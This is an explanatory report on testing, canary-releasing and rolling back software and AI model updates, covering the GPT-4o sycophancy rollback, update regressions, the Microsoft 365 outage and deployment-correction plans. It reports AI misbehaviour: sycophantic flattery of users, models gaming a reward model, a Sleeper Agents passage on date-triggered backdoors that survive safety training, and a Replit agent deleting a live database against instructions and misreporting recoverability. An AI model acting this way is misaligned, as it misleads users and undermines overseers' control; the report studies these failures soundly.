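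An update's effects also differ from user to user. Ordinary software updates sometimes fail only on certain hardware, but a vendor can list the hardware and include some of each kind in the canary group. With a chatbot, the effects may depend on the user's language, the subject of the question or whether the user leaves a session idle. A provider can make sure its canary group includes people who speak Thai or write code, but it will have more trouble covering every use that matters, because users keep inventing new ones.

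## Detecting changes in an AI model's behaviour

Behavioural faults are harder to catch in a canary release than crashes, because the provider needs the answers graded before it can compare the old and new versions. The grader may be a user clicking a button, a paid reviewer or another AI model, and each makes mistakes.

More data can overcome random mistakes by graders, but if the graders prefer the fault, a bigger trial only makes the wrong decision look safer. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025.

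### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the failure. OpenAI's later, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one updated model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

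The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The update also included better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

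The finished model then went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No reason to block the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
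| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged it. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*).

According to their investigation, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, OpenAI tried a handful of candidate models on users, and a version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. Choosing a model this way can itself favour sycophancy, because flattery gives a candidate an advantage. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top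 language.

OpenAI released the update because its test results were favourable, despite the doubts of a few experts. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

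Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem, and thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts. But OpenAI's failure differed from CrowdStrike's outage. CrowdStrike skipped the small first release that would have exposed its faulty file, while OpenAI ran a small trial in which people encountered the fault, but its measurements counted the fault as an improvement. A trial ten times as large, judged in the same way, would have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

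The comparison also had a weak control, because the previous version may already have been too sycophantic. Sam Altman said that the last couple of updates both were, and OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March. A canary release shows only the difference between two versions, so a fault that grows a little with each update may never look alarming.

### Why users approve of worse answers

Later experiments support the trial's result. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to give one model four personalities. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, and gave the fourth no special instructions. Then they measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of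 the time, the one without special instructions 60% and the strongly agreeable one 9%.

Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the plain one. Ratings for the two agreeable versions did not differ significantly from those for the plain one. A company that judged updates only by user satisfaction would therefore have rejected a switch from the plain version to the accurate one, but would have had no reason to reject a switch to the strongly agreeable one.

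The study had only about 50 raters for each version, too few to reveal small differences. It also tested accuracy separately from the discussions, and the accurate version may have lost points for its tone rather than for disagreeing.

People also choose flattery when they can compare AIs. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had found a similar preference in earlier experiments, even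 though the sycophantic answers could worsen people's judgement.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A classifier flagged those in which Claude might give a user false beliefs, or take over the user's moral judgements or personal decisions. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average.

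Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in a personal matter and often regretted it. Users can give a low rating when they notice a harm, but someone who believes something false doesn't know that anything is wrong. The data don't show whether the harmful answers caused the approval, because only some users leave ratings and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

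Approval is still worth measuring because it can reveal faults that annoy people, such as needless refusals or garbled text, but it is a poor way to detect faults that people like.

### How many conversations a trial needs

Suppose a provider has a grader that it trusts to recognise bad answers. It gives the old version to one group of users and the new version to another, and compares the share of bad answers in each. Call these shares p₁ and p₂. The number of graded conversations it needs in each group is roughly:

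n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an unchanged model will cause a false alarm in one trial out of twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means the trial will detect a real change of the chosen size four times out of five. For a rise from 10% to 10.5%, the bracket is 0.184 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so each group needs about 58,000 conversations.

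| Bad answers, old version | Bad answers, new version | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 58,000 |
| 1% | 1.05% | 640,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.105% | 6.4 million |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. This makes gradual decline hard to detect. If five updates in a row each add one percentage point of bad answers, detecting any one of those increases takes nearly 15,000 conversations per group. Comparing the fifth update with the version before the first takes only about 680 per group, so a provider that keeps an old version as a fixed reference can detect slow decline with far fewer conversations.

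A company that can grade 2,000 conversations a day, half from each version, needs 58 days to detect a rise in bad answers from 10% to 10.5%. OpenAI has plenty of conversations, but it would need an AI model to grade them, and the model would make mistakes. If it catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the number of conversations needed from each version rises from about 58,000 to about 124,000. The number also rises if the same people supply many of the conversations, and nearly doubles with ten conversations per user and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them.

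### Rare, slow and concentrated harms

OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. A trial would need about 112,000 users in each group to detect an update that raised that share by half, to 0.105%, and about 2.35 million in each group to detect one that raised it by a tenth. OpenAI could run trials of either size, but a small company could not. The smaller trial would also do some harm, because about 39 more people would show these signs in the test group than in the control group.

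The worst outcomes are rarer still. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. There were surely more cases than journalists could find, but OpenAI had no count of its own. At the time of the GPT-4o update, it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

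Harms that develop slowly also increase the number of people a trial needs. Suppose an update will eventually raise the share of bad outcomes from 10% to 15%, but only to 10.5% in the first week. A trial long enough to measure the full increase would need 680 people in each group, while a one-week trial would need 58,000. If the harm doesn't begin in the first week, a one-week trial can't detect it, however many people take part.

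Companies generally find it infeasible to run experiments long enough to see long-term outcomes directly, according to *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026). For changes to prompts, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a canary release to 5% to 10% of traffic, with 24 to 48 hours of monitoring.

A fault that affects only one group of users can barely change the average. If an update doubles bad answers from 10% to 20%, but only for the one user in twenty who writes in a particular language, the overall rate rises to 10.5%. The trial then needs 58,000 conversations per version to detect the change. If the provider examines that language separately, it needs only about 200 conversations in that language per version, which a random sample of 4,000 would supply.

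A provider can check groups separately only if it has thought of them and can identify them. If it examines twenty groups at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the update changed nothing. It can set a stricter threshold for each group, but this raises the required sample from 4,000 to about 7,500, which is still far smaller than 58,000.

### Answers that turn from right to wrong

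Before releasing a new model version, providers can also test it and the old version on the same questions. This takes fewer questions than giving each version a different set, because chance differences between the sets can't affect the result. If 1.5% of answers change from right to wrong and 1% change from wrong to right, the error rate rises by half a percentage point, and about 7,800 questions are enough to detect the increase.

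Research on such changes began with image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for an item that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of tested items that are negative flips. Average accuracy can hide these new errors. A model that improves from 80% to 85% may have corrected its answers on 8% of the items and introduced errors on another 3%.

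The best-known early study of changes in chatbots' behaviour is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76% on the same questions.

The June version of GPT-4 classified almost every number as composite, and because half of the numbers were prime, it scored about 50%. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, even the March version scored only 60%. GPT-4 had therefore not simply become worse at arithmetic, but for a customer whose program relied on the instruction, the effect was much the same.

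Researchers then tried to reduce negative flips through training. The method in *MUSCLE* (2024) reduced them by 40% in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two of Meta's open models, but by only 1% to 5% where the new model was much better than the old one.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found that flips were still common when they compared six pairs of old and new open models on six benchmarks. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one old version correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On one small coding benchmark, each old version solved between 43 and 125 problems, and its successor failed on 10 to 17 of these.

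Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that predict which answers flip, such as low confidence or a large shift in the probabilities the two versions give to the same text. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier maths, while the shift in probabilities helped more often on harder maths and code. No signal was best for every task or every update. The models tested were small and did not reason before answering, so flips may follow different patterns in the largest systems.

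The number of regressions after an update can also depend on the customer's prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search. For nearly all the model families, one of two prompts led to far more regressions than the other after an update. A provider can't test every prompt its customers have written, so customers have good reason to run their own tests.

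### Regression tests and their blind spots

Software engineers use regression tests to check that an update has not broken something that used to work. *Alteron* (2026) applies the idea to programs that classify text, by altering inputs in ways that should leave the decision the same. Over three updates and 81 comparisons, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some of the regressions appeared in versions that were more accurate overall.

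To detect a change in a chatbot, testers first have to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of several Claude models, in which a function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that Anthropic may have silently changed its infrastructure, but random variation could equally explain a single failure.

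*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) first compares a model with itself. The difference should be zero, so the spread of results around zero shows how large a change has to be to be distinguished from noise. With 30 questions on a subject, each asked in six wordings, the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

Kaplan then trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to produce changes of known strength. The models became more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. The change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so a single score averaged over all the questions would not have shown it.

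One of the models could reason before answering, and its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A provider that tests a model with long reasoning and later shortens it to save money, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, could therefore expose a fault that its tests had missed. But Kaplan made his changes deliberately, and nobody has shown that ordinary provider updates hide faults in this way.

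Tests on real users can catch faults that a fixed set of questions misses, provided the fault affects something the company measures. Meta tested successive models for its social chat characters on users for seven days each. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of eight new versions increased engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. The exception, version 12, reduced use per person by 2.9%.

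Before that test, a reward model trained on user traffic had scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations had done so only 43.7% of the time. Meta now treats a wide gap between the two, or a win rate above 65%, as a sign that a model has learned to game the reward model. This safeguard is useful and takes little effort, but it is meant to protect engagement, so a flattering model that people used more would pass. Meta even counted a rise in positive sentiment, from about 45% to 60% of responses, as an improvement.

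GitHub uses a wider set of measurements for Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes judging each A/B test by a full scorecard and hands-on testing rather than one favourable number. In an early trial of a combined model, programmers accepted fewer suggestions, so the team retrained it. Mistakes are easier to notice with Copilot than with a general chatbot, because a programmer who accepts a bad suggestion will often find out when the code runs.

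### What the remedies have achieved

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Sycophancy has fallen since. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the last GPT-4o model scores 0.145 on a sycophancy test and GPT-5's main model scores 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so part of this gain may come from the model learning the test. Early A/B tests are stronger evidence because they measured real traffic. In those tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

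OpenAI extended its tests to other behaviour that autumn. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new sets of test conversations, including one on emotional reliance. The addendum also describes an update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

These figures describe better models, so they provide little evidence about whether a test would stop a worse one. OpenAI may well have been right to release GPT-5.6 Sol despite its lower score in simulated conversations about self-harm, but a live trial again outweighed a warning from another source.

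A company can check whether its tests would block a bad update by creating one on purpose. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes removing key safety rules from a support-ticket assistant. The share of its answers that complied with policy fell by more than 90 percentage points, and the release gate blocked the update. The gate also blocked a subtler change that lowered compliance by only two points in one set of 60 tickets. Two points is about one ticket, so a gate this strict would probably block many harmless updates too.

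OpenAI also proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before launch. This might have helped in April 2025, when randomly chosen users in the A/B test liked HH but the most vocal users hated it as soon as it came out. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down. But volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and people in a fragile state of mind are probably the least likely to sign up and report that a chatbot agrees with them too much.

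Giving more weight to expert testers' judgement looks like the most valuable change, although the main evidence for it is one correct warning. Nobody has published how often such testers object to updates that turn out to be harmless. A company can use their impressions to decide what to measure. If HH had raised the share of flattering answers from 10% to 20%, grading about 200 answers from each version for flattery would probably have confirmed the testers' suspicion before launch.

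Outsiders can monitor a model without relying on the provider's judgement. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent models the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These fluctuate a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year.

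The researchers monitored 189 API services every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. A customer alerted to a change could rerun its own tests that day instead of waiting for complaints. The alert shows that something changed, perhaps the weights, the software or the chips, but not whether the answers got worse. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs. The method also needs an API, whereas OpenAI released the April 2025 update in ChatGPT.

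## Faults that appear late, and what a rollback can undo

An update can pass its tests, its canary stage and a full rollout, then fail months later because it contains a latent fault. Such a fault has no effect until particular conditions occur. A certain kind of data triggered the faults involving CrowdStrike's 21st field and Google's quota checks. Other triggers include a particular date, a full disk or unusually heavy traffic.

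A staged rollout increases the share of machines that run the new version, but it doesn't change the conditions they work under. Suppose a fault appears only at a level of traffic that occurs on one day in 120. The chance of seeing that traffic during a bake time of d days is 1 − (119/120)^d, which is 6% for a week, 22% for a month and 53% for three months. To be 95% sure of seeing it, the provider would have to wait about a year. Adding machines doesn't raise the chance, because they all run on the same days.

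### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, receives its traffic through servers that the company calls the networking gateway. In July 2026 Microsoft deployed a Windows fix made specially for these servers. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft's preliminary report, which describes a rollout over several weeks under the company's safe deployment process. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

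The fix contained a defect that caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, such as a list in memory, while other tasks wait. A machine with 8 processor cores can have at most 7 tasks waiting while one works, but a machine with 64 cores can have 63. In many designs, waiting tasks keep using processor time, so a busy server may end up spending most of its time on waiting. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, where the problem is milder. The software could therefore pass those tests and still fail on more powerful machines.

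Three things then coincided on 12 November. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, switched automatically from a separate gateway system to the one that Exchange used. Nearly 14% of the Exchange gateway's server capacity was out of service. Finally, the American working day reached its peak. Microsoft first blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated issue from the day before, but in its final report, Microsoft (2026), it attributed the gap to planned maintenance. It also said in that report that the three conditions together were within its normal operating range and would have been harmless without the defect.

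The failure spread because the remaining servers had to take on the load of those that failed. With 14% of the servers missing, each of the others carries 1 ÷ 0.86, or 1.16, times its usual load. If the Teams traffic added a fifth, that would rise to 1.4 times. If another quarter of the original fleet then locked up, each remaining server would carry almost twice its usual load, and with only a fifth of the fleet working, six times. Microsoft's traffic system sent users to healthy servers, as it should, and so overloaded those too.

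| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 12 November, 16:20 | Engineers receive an urgent alert about Exchange Online |
| Within two hours | More than 80% of the gateway servers are unresponsive at the worst point |
| 19:20 | Engineers establish that traffic has not risen overall, and that missing servers are pushing load onto the rest |
| 22:00 | Restarts and attempts to bypass faulty components have not worked |
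| Friday 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin installing a fix |
| 14:17 | Webmail is back to normal worldwide |
| 16:10 | Microsoft counts the impact as over |

*The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives Microsoft's official duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes, slightly less than the first press reports suggested. Clearing delayed email took longer, and Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until Saturday morning, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

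Microsoft had divided the gateway into separate units to keep a failure in one region from spreading, but a different problem, which the preliminary report did not explain, let it spread anyway. Exchange Online also could not switch to another gateway because the service is too large, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

After the Teams traffic moved, isolated servers began to fail in some regions, hours before the main outage. In hindsight, those failures were an early warning, the canary result that the July rollout could not provide. But a large fleet always has some broken servers, so engineers would have had to notice that these had failed in the same way.

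### Testing the conditions in advance

A provider can deliberately put servers under heavy load rather than wait for a busy day. In 2016 Facebook described Kraken, a system that shifts live traffic onto a chosen group of servers until they approach their limits, then backs off if users' requests slow down or fail. A canary could work in the same way. If Microsoft had put the July fix on a few of its newest gateway servers and sent them one and a half times their usual traffic, the lock contention might well have appeared that week.

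Such a test puts some real users at risk, so it has to be small and easy to stop. It also covers only the conditions its designers think of. They are likely to test heavy load, but less likely to test it on the newest hardware with an unfamiliar mix of Teams and Exchange traffic.

### What a rollback needs

By the time the fault appeared, the change was several months old, and Microsoft's usual rollback tools and feature flags could not quickly reverse it, according to Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president whom Constantin quotes. Engineers instead wrote a new update that returned the affected code to its earlier behaviour. It was ready to install 15 hours after the first alert.

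A change becomes harder to reverse as it ages. Engineers often delete a feature flag once everyone has the new code, because old flags clutter a program. Later updates may depend on the change. Restoring a server to its state in July would also remove every security patch installed since then. People are also less likely to suspect a change that has run for a long time without trouble.

A rollback works only if four conditions hold:

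- The engineers know which change to reverse.
- They have kept a good earlier version.
- They have a working control channel, meaning a way to send commands to the affected machines.
- The system can bear the restart.

| Outage | Known culprit | Good earlier version | Control channel | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Lost on crashed machines | Led to another crash |
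| Google, June 2025 | Within ten minutes | Yes, with the new checks off | Yes | Overloaded a database in one large region |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Hard to confirm with the tools down | Yes | Lost | Possible only in steps |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Not for at least three hours | Yes, but out of reach of the usual tools | Mostly | Failed until engineers installed the fix in batches |

The second condition can fail because a system can save the wrong version. In October 2025, Azure Front Door saved its faulty data as "last known good", so an automatic rollback would have reinstalled the fault. According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, Microsoft blocked further changes and then sent out a last known good configuration in phases. This must have been a clean copy, not the one the system had just saved.

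### Facebook's lost control channel

The third condition failed in Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021. Santosh Janardhan, then the company's vice president of infrastructure, explained the outage the next day in *More details about the October 4 outage*.

During routine maintenance, an engineer issued a command meant to measure the spare capacity of Facebook's backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. A checking tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.

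The second failure came from a safety feature. Facebook ran the DNS servers for names such as facebook.com at smaller sites around the world. If a server lost contact with the data centres, it was designed to treat its own connection as faulty and withdraw the routes that other networks used to reach it. That is sensible when one site has a problem, but this time every site lost contact at once. All of the DNS servers withdrew their routes, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unreachable.

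The change was easy to reverse in principle, since engineers knew how the backbone should be set up. But they normally reached the data centres over the network that had just failed, and the backup network was down too. Many of their internal tools also relied on the missing DNS servers. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict security made it slow to get in and to change the equipment. Service returned after about six hours.

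Janardhan thought the strict security was still a good tradeoff, because it protects against attacks every day and slows down recovery only in a rare disaster. That seems right for the buildings but less convincing for the network design, because a backup channel is supposed to work when the main one doesn't. Facebook had practised for the loss of a service, a data centre or a whole region, but never for the loss of the backbone.

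Those drills did help with the restart. Electricity use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres. A sudden return of traffic could have damaged anything from the power systems to the stores of frequently used data, so engineers brought services back gradually.

### Overload that sustains itself

The fourth condition, a system that can handle the restart, was hard to meet in several of these outages. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues describe the underlying problem in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). They define a metastable failure as one that continues after its trigger is gone because the system's response to the failure keeps it overloaded.

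Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. The programs sending them wait one second for a reply, then give up and retry once. Now suppose the network fails for ten seconds.

1. Thousands of requests pile up during the failure.
2. The network recovers, and the service starts on the pile in order.
3. Each new request joins the back of the queue and waits several seconds for an answer.
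4. Its sender has given up by then and sent a second copy, so 700 new requests a second become 1,400.
5. The service can handle only 1,000, most of them already abandoned, and the queue grows.

The service is now working at full capacity and helping almost nobody, although the network is fine. If the original load had been only 400 requests a second, repeats would have brought the total to 800, and the queue would have drained by itself. In this example, the service can recover unaided when its original load is below half its capacity. Between half and full capacity, it runs well, but a short shock can push it into a state from which it cannot recover by itself.

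The remedy is to reduce the load until the queue clears, usually by turning some users away, which is an unpleasant decision to make during an outage. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues examined 22 such failures at 11 organisations in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022). Repeated requests helped sustain more than half of the failures, and engineers ended more than half by cutting the load directly.

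ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that during Google's outage of June 2025, an overloaded database delayed recovery in the us-central1 region after engineers had turned off the faulty checks. Google explained in its incident report that thousands of restarting programs had contacted the database at once because they were not programmed to wait for random, increasing intervals before trying again. Engineers limited how many could start at once and sent some traffic to other databases. The region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

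Amazon had a clearer case that October of a failure that continued after engineers fixed the original fault. They had restored the missing DynamoDB address, but the system that tracks the company's physical servers then had so many to check that each check expired before it could finish and went back in the queue. Amazon called this "congestive collapse", and it ended only after engineers restricted incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

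The Microsoft outage fits the same description, at least in part. ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) quotes Lamanna's explanation that waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. The fix began to go out at 07:20 UTC, the middle of the night in North America, so the peak that had set off the failure was long over. Engineers brought the servers back in batches, starting with the Asia-Pacific region and then Europe. Microsoft had also made recovery gradual after the Azure Front Door failure a year earlier, to avoid overloading services as they returned, according to Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025).

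Reversing the faulty change may be necessary to fix a failure of this kind, but it is not enough. A company that has rehearsed its rollback only on a system with little traffic has not tested whether it would work when a day's worth of requests is waiting.

### Latent faults in model weights

AI models can have latent faults too, and these may be harder to find because nobody can read the weights the way an engineer reads code. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not stop the largest models from inserting the holes. One kind of training meant to find and correct bad behaviour instead taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

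A canary release of such a model in 2023 would have shown no fault, whether it had ten users or ten million. The researchers planted the fault deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar. More ordinary conditions can also arise only after testing. Customers may connect a model to a tool that did not exist when the provider tested it, or hold conversations far longer than any in the trial.

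Once a provider has found a fault in a hosted model, reversing it is technically easier than repairing a crashed laptop, because the provider controls the servers and can keep the old weights as a file. It does need enough chips loaded with the old version to serve everyone, which is one reason OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025. Identifying the cause is often harder, as Anthropic found when three bugs overlapped. But the biggest difficulties are outside the provider's servers.

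### Users who want the old model

Users can become attached to an AI model, which rarely happens with a faulty configuration file. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers in August 2025 after users complained. Sam Altman then wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models users relied on for work had been a mistake.

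OpenAI tried again more slowly, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but in a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is hundreds of thousands of people. Thousands signed petitions to keep it. Many described the model as warmer than its successors, and some described it as a companion.

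Their objections deserve some weight. A writer or a small business may have spent months learning how to get good results from one model, and a person who depends on a chatbot emotionally may suffer when it changes overnight. But OpenAI had found GPT-4o too eager to please, and a behavioural fault that users enjoy will produce this kind of loyalty. The number of complaints about a withdrawal is therefore a poor guide to whether the provider should go ahead.

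How quickly to withdraw a model depends on the fault. Notice and a period of overlap make sense for a model that is merely outdated. But if a model is encouraging delusions or helping people build weapons, keeping it available during a long notice period prolongs the harm that the withdrawal is meant to stop.

### Effects that outlast the faulty version

Even in ordinary software, a fault can have effects that remain after it is fixed. Microsoft eventually delivered all the business email that had queued during its November outage. But Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that some messages sent to personal mailboxes that had gone unopened for more than 30 days expired and went back to their senders. The outage also delayed a feature that removes malicious emails after delivery, so some of them probably stayed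 in inboxes longer than they should have.

AI agents use tools to carry out tasks, so they leave behind more changes than models that only answer questions. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. Its messages also stated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered the database from an earlier copy. Replit then began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

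Lemkin could recover because a copy existed and the damage was obvious. Restoring a copy can't undo an email that an agent has sent or an invoice it has paid. Small errors are also harder to find than a missing database. Suppose 10,000 agents each make 50 changes a day to customers' records, and a faulty update makes an extra 2% of those changes wrong. If the provider takes five days to notice, it can restore the old model in an hour, but its customers will have 50,000 extra wrong entries to find. They can narrow the search only if someone recorded which version of the model made each change.

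Advice can be just as hard to take back. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man of 60 who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which is poisonous over time. He took it for three months before he arrived at a hospital with paranoia and hallucinations, and he stayed for three weeks. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not tell exactly what the chatbot had recommended or whether he had misread it. Correcting the model in the second month would not have helped him unless the provider had also found and warned him.

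Carmakers write to owners when they recall a car. A chatbot company could similarly notify users who received an answer known to be dangerous, since it often keeps their conversations. It would have to search private messages to find those users, and the notices would not reach people who used the service without an account.

### Published weights

A company cannot roll back model weights once it has published them. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released the weights of the language model WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the model and posted copies elsewhere, and they continued to use it.

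Once a developer publishes a model for people to run on their own machines, it permanently loses control of those copies. It can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but it cannot make them. This also benefits users, because no faulty update can change their copies and no company can withdraw them. A staged release offers little protection because the first person to receive the file can pass it to everyone, so nearly all the testing has to happen before publication.

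### Plans for correcting deployed models

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a plan for correcting hosted models. Its four stages, adapted from the way security teams handle break-ins, are preparation, monitoring and analysis, carrying out the correction, and recovery followed by a review. The plan excludes models with published weights because developers could not enforce most of the measures on them.

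The central idea is that a company needs options between leaving a model alone and shutting it down. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds:

- restricting who may use the model, by blocking some users or admitting only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use it
- removing a capability, such as access to the web
- forbidding particular uses
- shutting the model down

They also advise companies to keep control over access to their models, to have a team responsible for corrections, and to tell business customers in advance that such measures may happen. Advance warning matters because a hospital or bank that builds on a model may suffer its own outage when the model is withdrawn, and a developer that fears angry customers may then wait too long to withdraw it. If the contract allows an emergency withdrawal, customers have a reason to prepare a substitute.

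AI companies have since adopted parts of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 stated that if a deployed model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide, even as an interim measure, Anthropic would replace it with a less capable one. This is close to a rollback plan, though the company can change its own policy.

xAI used narrower measures in January 2026, after people had used Grok to create sexualised images of real people without their consent. It first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, a limit on who could use the feature. Critics, including the British government, objected that this merely put an abusive tool behind a payment. Within a week the company announced a limit on the capability itself, blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The order suggests that xAI had not worked out beforehand which restriction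 fitted which harm, and neither measure removed images that people had already copied elsewhere.

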